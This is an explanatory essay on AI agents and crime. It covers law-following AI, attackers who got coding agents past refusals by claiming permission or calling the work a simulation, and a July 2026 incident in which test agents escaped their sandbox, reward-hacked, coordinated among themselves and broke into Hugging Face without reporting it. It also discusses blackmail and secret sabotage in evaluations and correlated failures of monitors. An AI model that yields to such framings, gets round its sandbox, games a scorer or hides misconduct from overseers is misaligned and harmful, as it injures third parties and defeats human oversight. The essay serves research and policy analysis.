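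O'Keefe and colleagues propose building agents that refuse illegal orders and also refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The law would place duties directly on the agents without giving them the full rights of a person, and would bar any agent from certain government jobs unless it had demonstrated that it rigorously follows the law. They prefer the law to a developer's moral values because elected legislatures make it, and a private company's values may reflect only one political side. The documents that guide the behaviour of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models already include instructions against illegal acts.

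*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records objections raised when more than forty scholars discussed the proposal in Cambridge in August 2025. Some thought that making owners pay for the harm their agents do could be enough for private companies. Others doubted this, because insurers would often bear the cost, and insurance does not seem to have made companies more careful about cybersecurity. Few disputed that lawsuits deter government agents less when the agents are machines.

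Another objection is that agents might follow the law too strictly. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules, and an agent that never bends a rule could enforce provisions that legislators never meant to apply so strictly. An agent that learned that men commit more violent crimes might also unfairly refuse a request from a man that it would accept from a woman. Some participants feared that treating agents as bearers of legal duties would draw attention away from the companies that build them. Others saw no fair way to judge an agent's guilt without giving it some rights, such as a right to counsel.

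*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) considers the technical feasibility of law-following AI as well as its legal basis. These are separate problems, since a legislature could impose duties on agents before anyone knew how to build agents that reliably fulfil them. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves concede that current training methods offer no strong guarantee that agents will do so.

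Against criminals, the proposal's biggest weakness is that they can choose other agents. O'Keefe and colleagues expect healthy demand for henchmen if anyone offers them. A government can require its own departments to use law-following agents and companies to sell only those, but a gang can run a model that doesn't follow the law. The proposal therefore gives more protection against a corrupt official than against a hacker, and how much it protects against hackers depends on how capable the models that don't follow the law are.

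### When agents refused to attack

On 4 November 2026 the security company Acronis published an investigation of BOSSAI, its name for a group of 12 agents that one person directed against organisations in 11 countries. The operator assigned tasks and followed the agents' progress through the messaging apps WeChat and LINE, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). Several of the tools did not require approval to run.

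According to Cybernews, the campaign's agents took case records from the dispatch system of Taipei's emergency services and gathered about 206,800 records of home phone numbers in Mexico. They also identified 489 possible targets at 45 Thai universities and copied data from three of them.

But the operator had to do this without the best models. Cybernews reports that commercial models helped build the infrastructure but refused every prompt to find or exploit a weakness. Chinese open-source models also refused, and lectured the operator on cyber law. The operator instead ran open-weight models, which anyone can download, on local hardware. These models were less effective and had too little computing power, and the agents made many mistakes.

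The refusals therefore made the campaign less effective but did not stop it. Nobody knows how much more the operator would have stolen with a stronger model. The operator was also unusually skilled, and Acronis's researchers described the system as the kind many professionals strive to build. Someone with less skill might have given up after the first refusals. As the help with infrastructure suggests, an agent can refuse a harmful task only if it can tell that the task is harmful, and setting up a server looks much the same whatever the server is for.

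### When agents complied

Other attackers met much less resistance. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker with little skill who breached at least 14 companies with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, often by giving vague instructions and letting Claude work out the rest. Researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 of the attacker's sessions. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* reports that Claude refused nine times and Codex once, or at most one refusal per hundred sessions.

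The attacker got past most of the agents' reluctance by claiming to have permission for the work. Most refusals came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data, which the models often identified as something a legitimate security tester would not do. The attacker eventually got a list of suggestions anyway, though the logs do not show that any of these earned money.

Satter (2026), in *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies*, reports that the ransomware gang Aur0ra persuaded a commercial coding agent to carry out hundreds of malicious operations by presenting them as a simulation. The agent refused only a handful of times. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among Anthropic's strongest models. An analyst who studied the chats guessed that the agent made the hackers 30 to 50% faster.

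These cases seem typical. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* found that, on every platform it examined, a simple claim of permission was usually enough to get a model to comply. Refusals made little difference. One attacker switched to an uncensored version of the model, which did the job without objection. In another case, the model objected only after the attacker had finished building the tools.

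In the two cases with recovered chats, the agents mostly helped because they accepted a false account of the work. Criminals deceive human helpers too, but a human who works on a crime for weeks can look around, ask a colleague or notice that the supposed client is paying a ransom. An agent sees little beyond what its director shows it. Even an agent that always tries to obey the law could help a burglar who convincingly claims to be testing the locks.

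The agents did not inform on their directors, but their records provided evidence of what the directors had done. Gambit, the security company that studied Aur0ra's operation, reviewed 28 chat sessions that the gang had left exposed, and Acronis found about 9 gigabytes of BOSSAI's logs. The attacker in the OALABS case had asked Claude to edit a résumé that contained the attacker's full name and location. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that erasable memory would leave the police with less evidence, while Köbis and colleagues thought that delegating to machines might leave more. Careless directors have left a great deal of evidence so far, but these cases would not include a director who deleted everything.

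Newer models may be harder to misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only misuse it covers of the stronger Fable or Mythos-class models is one case of distillation, which means training another model on their answers. Better refusals could explain this, but so could higher prices or closer monitoring. Anthropic selected the cases for being notable or novel, so they are not a count of all misuse.

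### The strongest model that will obey

A gang leader whose accomplices refuse has to find other people, who may refuse for the same reasons, but someone directing AI agents can switch to a different model within minutes. The director's power is therefore roughly that of the strongest model that will do the work, whether or not the director has to deceive it. That model was a weak local one for BOSSAI's operator and a commercial one for Aur0ra.

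Refusals still matter because they leave the director with more of the work. If a person does 5% of the work and agents do the rest, the agents can multiply that person's output by at most 20. If the agents refuse another 20% of the work and the person has to do it by hand, the limit falls to 4. The person can recover some of the loss by using a weaker model that accepts those tasks, depending on how well it performs them. Refusals will protect less as freely available models improve, unless those models also become harder to use for crime.

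Training a model to refuse its users' harmful requests does not protect anyone from an agent that forms a harmful aim on its own. Perfect obedience would prevent such attacks, but it would also make the agent carry out a criminal's orders. To resist a criminal, an agent needs some disposition that outweighs its orders, and its developer has to trust that disposition. Law-following AI keeps the risk of trusting it small by requiring the agent only to refuse, rather than act against its director.

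A malicious AI agent that wants help from other agents also depends on their dispositions, and they may be no more dependable than a gang leader's accomplices. In July 2026, for example, some of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face.

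## An attack that no person ordered: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and no person had told them to. OpenAI had started them to take a test of hacking skill, each on its own and cut off from the internet. They got out of the test environment, reached systems outside OpenAI and worked together for days. Few of the agents declined to take part. OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a collective of agents attacking without authorisation.

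The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its network and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently related to the test or to a similar one, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were involved.

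### How a broken test led to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of text, called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into through the known flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%.

Agents stuck on those tasks drove the incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among the 198 unsolved tasks. The 700 solved tasks made up the other 7%, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one (93/198 divided by 7/700).

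These agents rarely complained or gave up when given an impossible assignment, as a person probably would. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but without the safeguards in the customer version, which might have prevented the attack. OpenAI also let some agents work for far longer than its products allow, to find the limit of their abilities. The more reasoning an agent could do, the more likely it was to find other agents and join them. An agent with a small computing budget fails an impossible task and stops, but one that can run for days has time to exhaust the permitted methods and try others.

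Training had also rewarded rule-breaking. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the research model and found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more often as the run went on. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, the agent briefly asked whether this was allowed, then continued, "We just need solve. Fine."

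The contact between agents also began in training. In May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking other agents for it, and others began leaving notes too. OpenAI thinks this grew out of legitimate training in which agents work in teams using a tool made for that purpose. A team at OpenAI noticed the notes in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not realize how significant they were. Engineers rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the notes, and testing resumed on 7 July.

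The next evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that others were running at the same time and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what had become a shared message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The 1,200 were a small part of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started.

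Within hours the agents had worked out their flags without solving the tasks, and they could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer, the program that marks the test, would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. They therefore spent days looking for a way to fool this check, although OpenAI's scorer did not perform it.

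Agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of earlier attempts at the test, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed online, and shared them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent got limited access to the company's servers. When a second agent did the same and posted the method, hundreds of others stopped their work to join in. Participation spread from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90% of the 533 active at the time, although some may have taken part only briefly.

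The agents gained nothing from the attack, and in the days that Wijk and colleagues studied, they never found a general way to fool the scorer. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all 11 main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages from other agents. The 93% figure suggests that without the impossible tasks, few agents would have looked for the board. But agents had already probed forbidden systems and left notes for one another during training, on tasks unrelated to hacking, such as filling in a spreadsheet. Removing the broken tasks from ExploitGym would probably have prevented this attack but left the model just as inclined to respond badly to the next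 broken task.

### Agents that directed other agents

The agent that started the board had little of its budget left. On the morning of 9 July, it passed its notes to a newcomer whose name began with PHASEONE, which had the same task and far more budget. The newcomer divided the search for a way to cheat into several projects and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on the first day to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier.

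PHASEONE's assignments reached agents it had not messaged itself, because agents that accepted an assignment often split it up and passed on the pieces. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE. AI agents were therefore the directors in this collective. PHASEONE sent some assignments for the attack on Hugging Face, but other agents led it and gave each participant a part of the work. They included the agent that first ran commands on the company's servers.

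PHASEONE also appointed recruiters. Some experiments could reveal how the scorer worked but would probably ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so the recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget and pressed them to volunteer. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off. Another agent told it that it had no chance of passing anyway and that the result would save "hundreds", and asked it to "please honor commit". In its reasoning, the reluctant agent weighed a "gut" objection to wasting its remaining budget against fairness to the others, and concluded that it should go ahead.

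A gang leader would normally need money or threats to get that much from an accomplice, but an appeal to the common good was often enough for these agents. The investigators saw only a few explicit trades of favours, and did not notice agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

Agents also readily accepted one another's authority. In one exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent had stopped short of running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent, which had no more right to permit the attack, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

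The collective was often disorderly. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. But the attack moved fast because the agents never had to wait for a person. Less than 13 hours after running their first commands on one Hugging Face server, they had administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

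### Refusals and silence

Some agents refused to take part or limited what they did. One wrote that the others were breaking into Hugging Face's servers and called this "clearly unethical," adding, "We won't." Another continued but avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines. A third found it could send email from a system the agents had broken into, and asked the board whether it might write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the agent that had asked complied. Some of their training against manipulating people therefore still worked, though it is strange that they objected to a polite email in the middle of a break-in.

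Most of the agents were copies of one model. They did not all respond alike, but the differences mattered little in practice. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns only rarely limited what agents did. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

None of the agents told a human about the attack. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting was not part of their task. Others reasoned that they had no way to report it, although they did not look for one. Human conspirators would have been very unlikely to keep quiet so consistently. If 700 people each had an independent 1% chance of informing, the chance that none of them did would be 0.99^700, or less than one in a thousand.

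### The reasons agents gave for joining

To find out why agents joined, the investigators looked at 100 that joined in the busiest hour of 11 July. They used other AI agents to label every reason in each agent's written reasoning, so one agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
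| Gaining credentials or access that all could use | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment. If the labels are roughly right, most joined because they expected the attack to help with the test, and far fewer because another agent told them to. The coordinators did more to divide up the work than to make agents want to do it. Many agents hoped to find something worth sharing at Hugging Face but had no clear idea of how it would help.

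The labels are less reliable than the counts of agents and messages. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered a few of the attackers. Those agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which could make the attackers' motives look better than they were. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels closely. They also could not rule out that the analysing agents had lied to them, though they noticed no case of it.

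OpenAI limited the investigation too. It chose the dates and could remove confidential information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in a few places, which they marked. They could not run the research model themselves. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so that part of the explanation relies on the account of OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how people see the incident.

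### Rogue AI or careless engineering

Soon after the first disclosures, the writer Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that this was a misaligned AI going rogue. Some people had played the incident down because the agents were only trying to pass a test, as OpenAI had asked. Alexander replied that misalignment was always going to look like this. In the best-known thought experiment on the subject, the AI is also following instructions when it turns the whole world into paperclips, because someone told it to make as many as possible.

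Alexander also traced such aims to how the models are trained. Early language models learned to predict text and seemed to have no goals. Companies then trained them to succeed at tasks such as coding and hacking, which could teach them to pursue success on the current task, repeat whatever had brought success before, and acquire abilities that help with many tasks. The later reports fit this fairly well. Agents did more forbidden probing as training rewarded it, and two-thirds of those in the table aimed to get access that all of them could use. Alexander assumed that the agents were after the test answers, while most seem to have focused more on the scorer, but this changes little in the argument.

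Others blame the engineering. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem. Haldar accepts that a permissive setup makes sense for researchers who want to see a model's raw abilities, but says OpenAI should have followed ordinary security practice by monitoring the traffic in and out of the test environment and keeping the record of the agents' actions where the agents could not alter it. Recorded Future, a company that sells security services, similarly argues that OpenAI should have strengthened the other barriers when it removed the models' safeguards. It adds that the agents used mostly familiar techniques, and that most of the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered were part of failed attempts.

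Both criticisms convincingly explain how the agents got out and why OpenAI took so long to notice, but not why the agents tried to get out. If a bank leaves its vault open and a cashier takes the money, the bank has been careless, but it still makes sense to ask why the cashier took it. Better isolation might have prevented the attack while still leaving OpenAI with a model that looks for a way past the rules whenever it gets stuck.

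Newport, a computer scientist, objects to a different step in the argument in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the use of the agents' written reasoning as evidence of motives. Studies have found that models sometimes produce plausible reasoning that has little to do with how they reached their answer. Models are also trained on many stories about AI escaping human control, and tend to imitate them when a prompt mentions that they are AI. Newport therefore thinks that presenting selected snippets as signs of malicious intent borders on "research malpractice".

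Newport first described the swarm as a few programs that each delegated parts of their job to helpers, as popular coding agents do. On 1 September Newport added a correction, because the investigators' report implied that OpenAI had run many hundreds of separate agents. Cooperation among separate agents is harder to dismiss as a routine feature of the software, although Newport notes that a model tuned for cooperation might be expected to cooperate.

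The objection to reading motives into text weakens the table of reasons, but much of the case for a harmful aim does not depend on the text. The agents already had their flags, yet they kept working for days on how the scorer would judge them. A reader of Newport's essay pointed out that describing them as believing in a second check leads to the testable prediction that, without that belief, they would not have done much of what they did. The written reasoning also often matched the actions that followed. For instance, the agent whose email proposal was vetoed concluded that it should not send the email.

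The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a series of rising and falling "civilizations". The neuroscientist Anil Seth warned that such language could distract people from OpenAI's lax precautions and lead some to conclude that the agents are conscious and deserve legal rights, according to Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. Patel replied that no one can make sense of the agents' behaviour without words such as "intention" and "motivation".

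People can use these words without taking a position on consciousness. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke compares the agents to Stockfish, a chess program. Saying "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a move better than saying it is multiplying numbers, and nobody who says it thinks the program has feelings. Using these words also doesn't excuse OpenAI. If overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, Goedecke writes, people would still blame the company without denying that the interns had intentions.

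### The sense in which the agents were malicious

OpenAI told the agents to pass the test using only the intended flaw in each program. The agents themselves came up with breaking into Hugging Face as an intermediate aim. Recorded Future is right that the incident does not reveal an independent, malicious objective, if that means a wish to hurt Hugging Face, but an agent can be malicious without wanting that.

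Whether the agents acted knowingly is harder to establish. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some called it unauthorised or unethical. A few gave harmless-sounding descriptions to hostile material they submitted to Hugging Face, which is hard to explain unless something in the system registered that the company would object. But the investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended. The word "malicious" fits some of the 700 agents well, but others may have joined because everyone else on the board was doing so, without reasoning about harm.

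Evidence from inside a model would be stronger than anything it writes. Alexander describes an earlier case in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos came across the answers to a test it was taking. Anthropic was trying out a tool at the time that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the output was about how to avoid being found out. Reading a model's internal activity this way is close to the test Shah and colleagues proposed for deciding whether the reason for a harm lies inside a system. But this was a different company's model, and nobody has published a similar reading of OpenAI's agents.

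Anthropic's four incidents are less clearly malicious. Its September 2026 assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers these cases, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

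Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. If they had had no way to tell, their actions would have been plain mistakes. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. A person who behaved like this would be guilty of recklessness rather than malice, whereas many of OpenAI's agents recognised Hugging Face as an outside company and attacked it anyway.

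For a developer, an aim that comes from training differs in kind from one that comes from a criminal. OpenAI can repair broken tasks, and it is now expanding the training that rewards models for reporting an impossible task or stopping safely. If that works, it would remove the reason for an attack like the one in July, but it would not affect a criminal's motive for stealing from Hugging Face. For Hugging Face, the problem was much the same as with a human intruder, who could have used the exposed credentials and server flaws just as effectively.

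## Many criminals or many copies: how shared flaws change the risk

Most of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face were copies of one model, whereas 700 human hackers would each have had their own upbringing and motives. A population of copies can therefore contain as many harmful actors, on average, as a population of people and still pose very different risks.

### Two populations with the same average

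Suppose that each of N = 1,000 people is harmful with probability p = 1%, independently of the others. Let X be 1 if a given person is harmful and 0 if not. X has an average of p, and because X² = X, its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of independent quantities add up, so the number of harmful people has an average of Np = 10 and a variance of

Np(1 − p) = 9.9

The standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is the square root of that, about 3. Nearly every such population has between 2 and 20 harmful people.

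Now replace the people with 1,000 copies of one model that has a 1% chance of containing a harmful flaw. Either every copy has the flaw or none does, so the number of harmful copies is N times a single X. Multiplying a quantity by N multiplies its variance by N²:

N²p(1 − p) = 9,900

The average number of harmful copies is still 10, but the standard deviation is now about 99, because there are none in 99 cases out of 100 and 1,000 in the remaining case.

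Most real populations probably fall between these extremes. If any two actors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total consists of N separate variances plus N(N − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p) each, which gives

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Setting ρ to 0 or 1 recovers the two earlier results. For a value in between, suppose that nothing triggers the agents on nine days out of ten. On the tenth day something does, and each agent then has an independent 10% chance of doing harm. The average is again 10 a day, but ρ is about 0.09 and the standard deviation is 30. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) proves that any pattern of joint behaviour can be described in this way, as actors who behave independently once some hidden circumstance has fixed their individual probabilities.

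| 1,000 actors, 10 harmful on average | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 50 | Chance of more than 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Partly correlated (ρ = 0.09) | 30 | 10% | practically 0 |
| Identical | 99 | 1% | 1% |

Partial correlation can be worse than full correlation. The partly correlated agents overwhelm a police force that can handle 50 attackers at once ten times as often as the identical ones do.

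A larger population doesn't make the total much more predictable either. Among a million independent people, the standard deviation shrinks to 1% of the average, which is why insurers can predict burglaries. Among a million of the partly correlated agents, it stays at three times the average, because the effects of a shared cause don't average out across a population the way individual bad luck does.

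### A criminal's fleet and a developer's flaw

A criminal who directs agents also makes them act alike, so human malice can produce correlated harm too. Suppose 1,000 people run 100 agents each, and each person has a 1% chance of being malicious. About 10 fleets will do harm, or 1,000 agents out of 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 315. That is larger than the standard deviation for people without agents, but it is the same 31% of the average, because the owners still decide independently. If all 100,000 agents ran on one model with a 1% chance of a shared flaw, the standard deviation would be almost 10,000.

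A criminal can direct only as many agents as they can pay for or steal, but a flaw in a model affects every agent that runs on it. Most of these agents belong to people who installed them in good faith and gave them passwords and permission to change files. If a hospital uses the flawed model for scheduling, and perhaps also to watch its network for intruders, those agents already have access that a criminal's agents would have to break in to get.

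*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the failure of many agents built on the same or similar models. Companies often run several agents so that one can cover for another, but agents with the same model can fail on the same inputs. This can happen without any contact, unlike failures in which agents imitate one another.

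Criminals may be able to gain some of this reach by exploiting flaws that models share. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research in which inputs designed to fool one model also fooled others, to the extent that the models had a similar structure. An attacker who found a text that turned one company's agent against its owner could try the same text on every other company that uses the same model.

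### "My good AI against your bad AI"

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in early 2024 that the contest would be "my good AI against your bad AI". If an AI system behaves badly, whether someone intended it to or designed it poorly, he expects smarter and better-behaved systems to take it down, as police and armies do with violent people. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he also believes that people are fundamentally good, which would mean that well-meaning users outnumber the others.

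A society can protect itself from human criminals by outnumbering them. If 1% of people are criminals, a population of 1,000 has about 990 decent people and 10 criminals, and that ratio hardly changes from one population to the next. If the 1,000 are instead copies of one AI model, with a 1% chance of a shared flaw that makes them all malicious, good agents still outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1 on average. But when the flaw is present, no good agents are left to protect anyone. More defenders help against criminals, but more copies of the flawed model don't help, so this is a difference in kind for a society that relies on outnumbering attackers.

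LeCun's argument therefore holds only if the good agents fail independently of the bad ones. He told TIME that people need diverse AI assistants for the same reason they need a diverse press. That diversity would help if the assistants differed in whatever causes the flaw, but a thousand assistants with different languages and opinions could still all be built on one freely available model and share its flaws.

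*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gave an early account of apparently good AI turning bad all at once. In this scenario, training happens to produce some systems that seek influence. They behave well for years because being useful is the best way to gain influence, and people hand over more and more to them. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from a catastrophe than from cooperating. Such a catastrophe might start with a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The systems need not be copies of one model, because they would all face the same incentive at about the same time.

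In the comments, Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose, giving them reason to police one another. He compared them to world leaders, who could in theory all launch coups on the same day but are unlikely to unless they can coordinate. Wei Dai answered that something similar happened in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords without especially strong coordination. The example also weakens the contrast with humans, because people under the same pressures can turn on a government together. Assuming that people act independently is therefore only an approximation too, though a fairly good one for ordinary crime.

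Defenders can reduce the danger by using several different safeguards, but Dung and Mai (2025) point out that how well this works depends on how correlated the safeguards' failures are. Suppose two monitoring systems each miss 5% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 0.25% of attacks get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.2, about 1.2% do, nearly five times as many. If both miss exactly the same attacks, the second monitor adds nothing.

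AI monitors may also be more lenient toward systems that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a version of the test with known answers.

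### How alike different models' mistakes are

If models from different companies failed independently, a mixture of them would offer much of the protection that LeCun's argument assumes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how independent the errors of more than 350 models were. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a harder set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models made more similar mistakes if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. So the best models, which defenders would most like to combine,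 may be the least independent.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewing the top quarter. If the rankings had been random, all 20 employers would have rejected only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20). With real models, they rejected about 20%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, but the result shows that 20 separate decisions can provide far fewer than 20 independent checks when the models making them are alike.

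Voting doesn't solve this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer and outvoted those that were right.

Other measurements suggest that similarity depends on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. For Claude and Gemini alone, it was 0.74. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 quite different tasks, the figure for Claude and Gemini was only 0.12, while a group of other models reached 0.90. If a company picks two models because they differ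 on one task, they might still fail together on another.

The size of these figures is also open to dispute. Jo and colleagues show that much of the apparent similarity can disappear, or even turn slightly negative, after accounting for some questions being harder than others. Two students can both fail the hardest question in an exam without having copied. But the correction can also hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated because any question that all of them missed counted as hard. The similarity appeared when they added models from other companies.

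Defending agents can fail together because they are alike or because the attack was hard to spot. The harm to the victim is the same either way, but replacing half of the agents with another company's model helps only in the first case.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) gives a more cautious estimate. It tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and adjusted for how tempting each wrong answer was. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum), shared errors averaged about 0.14, falling from 0.167 for the pairs of models that produced text in the most similar way to 0.086 for the least similar pairs. This scale differs from ρ, and wrong answers are not attacks. But if harmful behaviour were correlated to about this degree, the standard deviation for 1,000 agents would be 9 to 13 times that for independent actors.

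### How alike their misbehaviour is

Researchers have compared models' misbehaviour much less often than their wrong answers. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that models from every developer it tested resorted to acts such as blackmail in at least some fictional scenarios. The researchers thought this consistency pointed to a fundamental risk rather than one company's quirk, according to Fortune (2025). But they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, which probably made them look more alike than they would with other options. Even so, the rates varied widely. In one scenario, DeepSeek-R1 chose to kill a man 94% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did, as LawAI notes.

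Newer tests found a similar spread. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory where the agent had objected to an experiment and been overruled. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly in 1 of 20, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Many of those ten interfered openly, by pausing the work and telling the team. Lynch and colleagues had developed the scenario partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a different scenario might have exposed another model. *SysAdmin* (2026) found some power-seeking in all the leading models it tested, but their habits were similar within a model family and differed between families.

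These results give some support to mixing models from different developers. Many of them may tend to interfere, but secret interference, which is more dangerous, is concentrated in one.

### One model, different behaviour

The 11 runs out of 20 also show that copies of one model can act differently in the same scenario. If 1,000 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro faced that scenario separately, the best guess from these runs is that about 550 would sabotage the experiment. Lynch and colleagues saw the same variation in GPT-5.5, which helped a fictional company founder mislead investors in one run and refused in another.

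Small accidents can lead two copies of a model to behave differently. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a model that tried the same programming tasks twice passed once and failed once on 11.5% of them, even with its randomness set to the minimum. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes two runs of a model that kept notes for itself. Both runs started from the same notes but wrote different first entries. After that, one recorded the truth 148 times out of 150, and the other recorded a falsehood 146 times.

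Misbehaviour also seems to cluster within runs. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classed 12.6% of 2,583 emails between business agents as misaligned, for example because they contained false claims. An agent sent about 33 emails per run on average. If each email had independently had a 12.6% chance of being misaligned, about 99% of runs would have contained at least one misaligned email, but only 75% did. Differences between the models, and runs with few emails, could explain some of the gap.

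Agents' circumstances can shift these rates greatly. In the 2025 blackmail test, Claude blackmailed 55% of the time when it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% when it concluded it was being evaluated, according to thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reviews many studies in which a prompt's format, or irrelevant text in it, changed what models did. Since companies give their agents different instructions and data, a flaw in the model will rarely show in all the agents at once.

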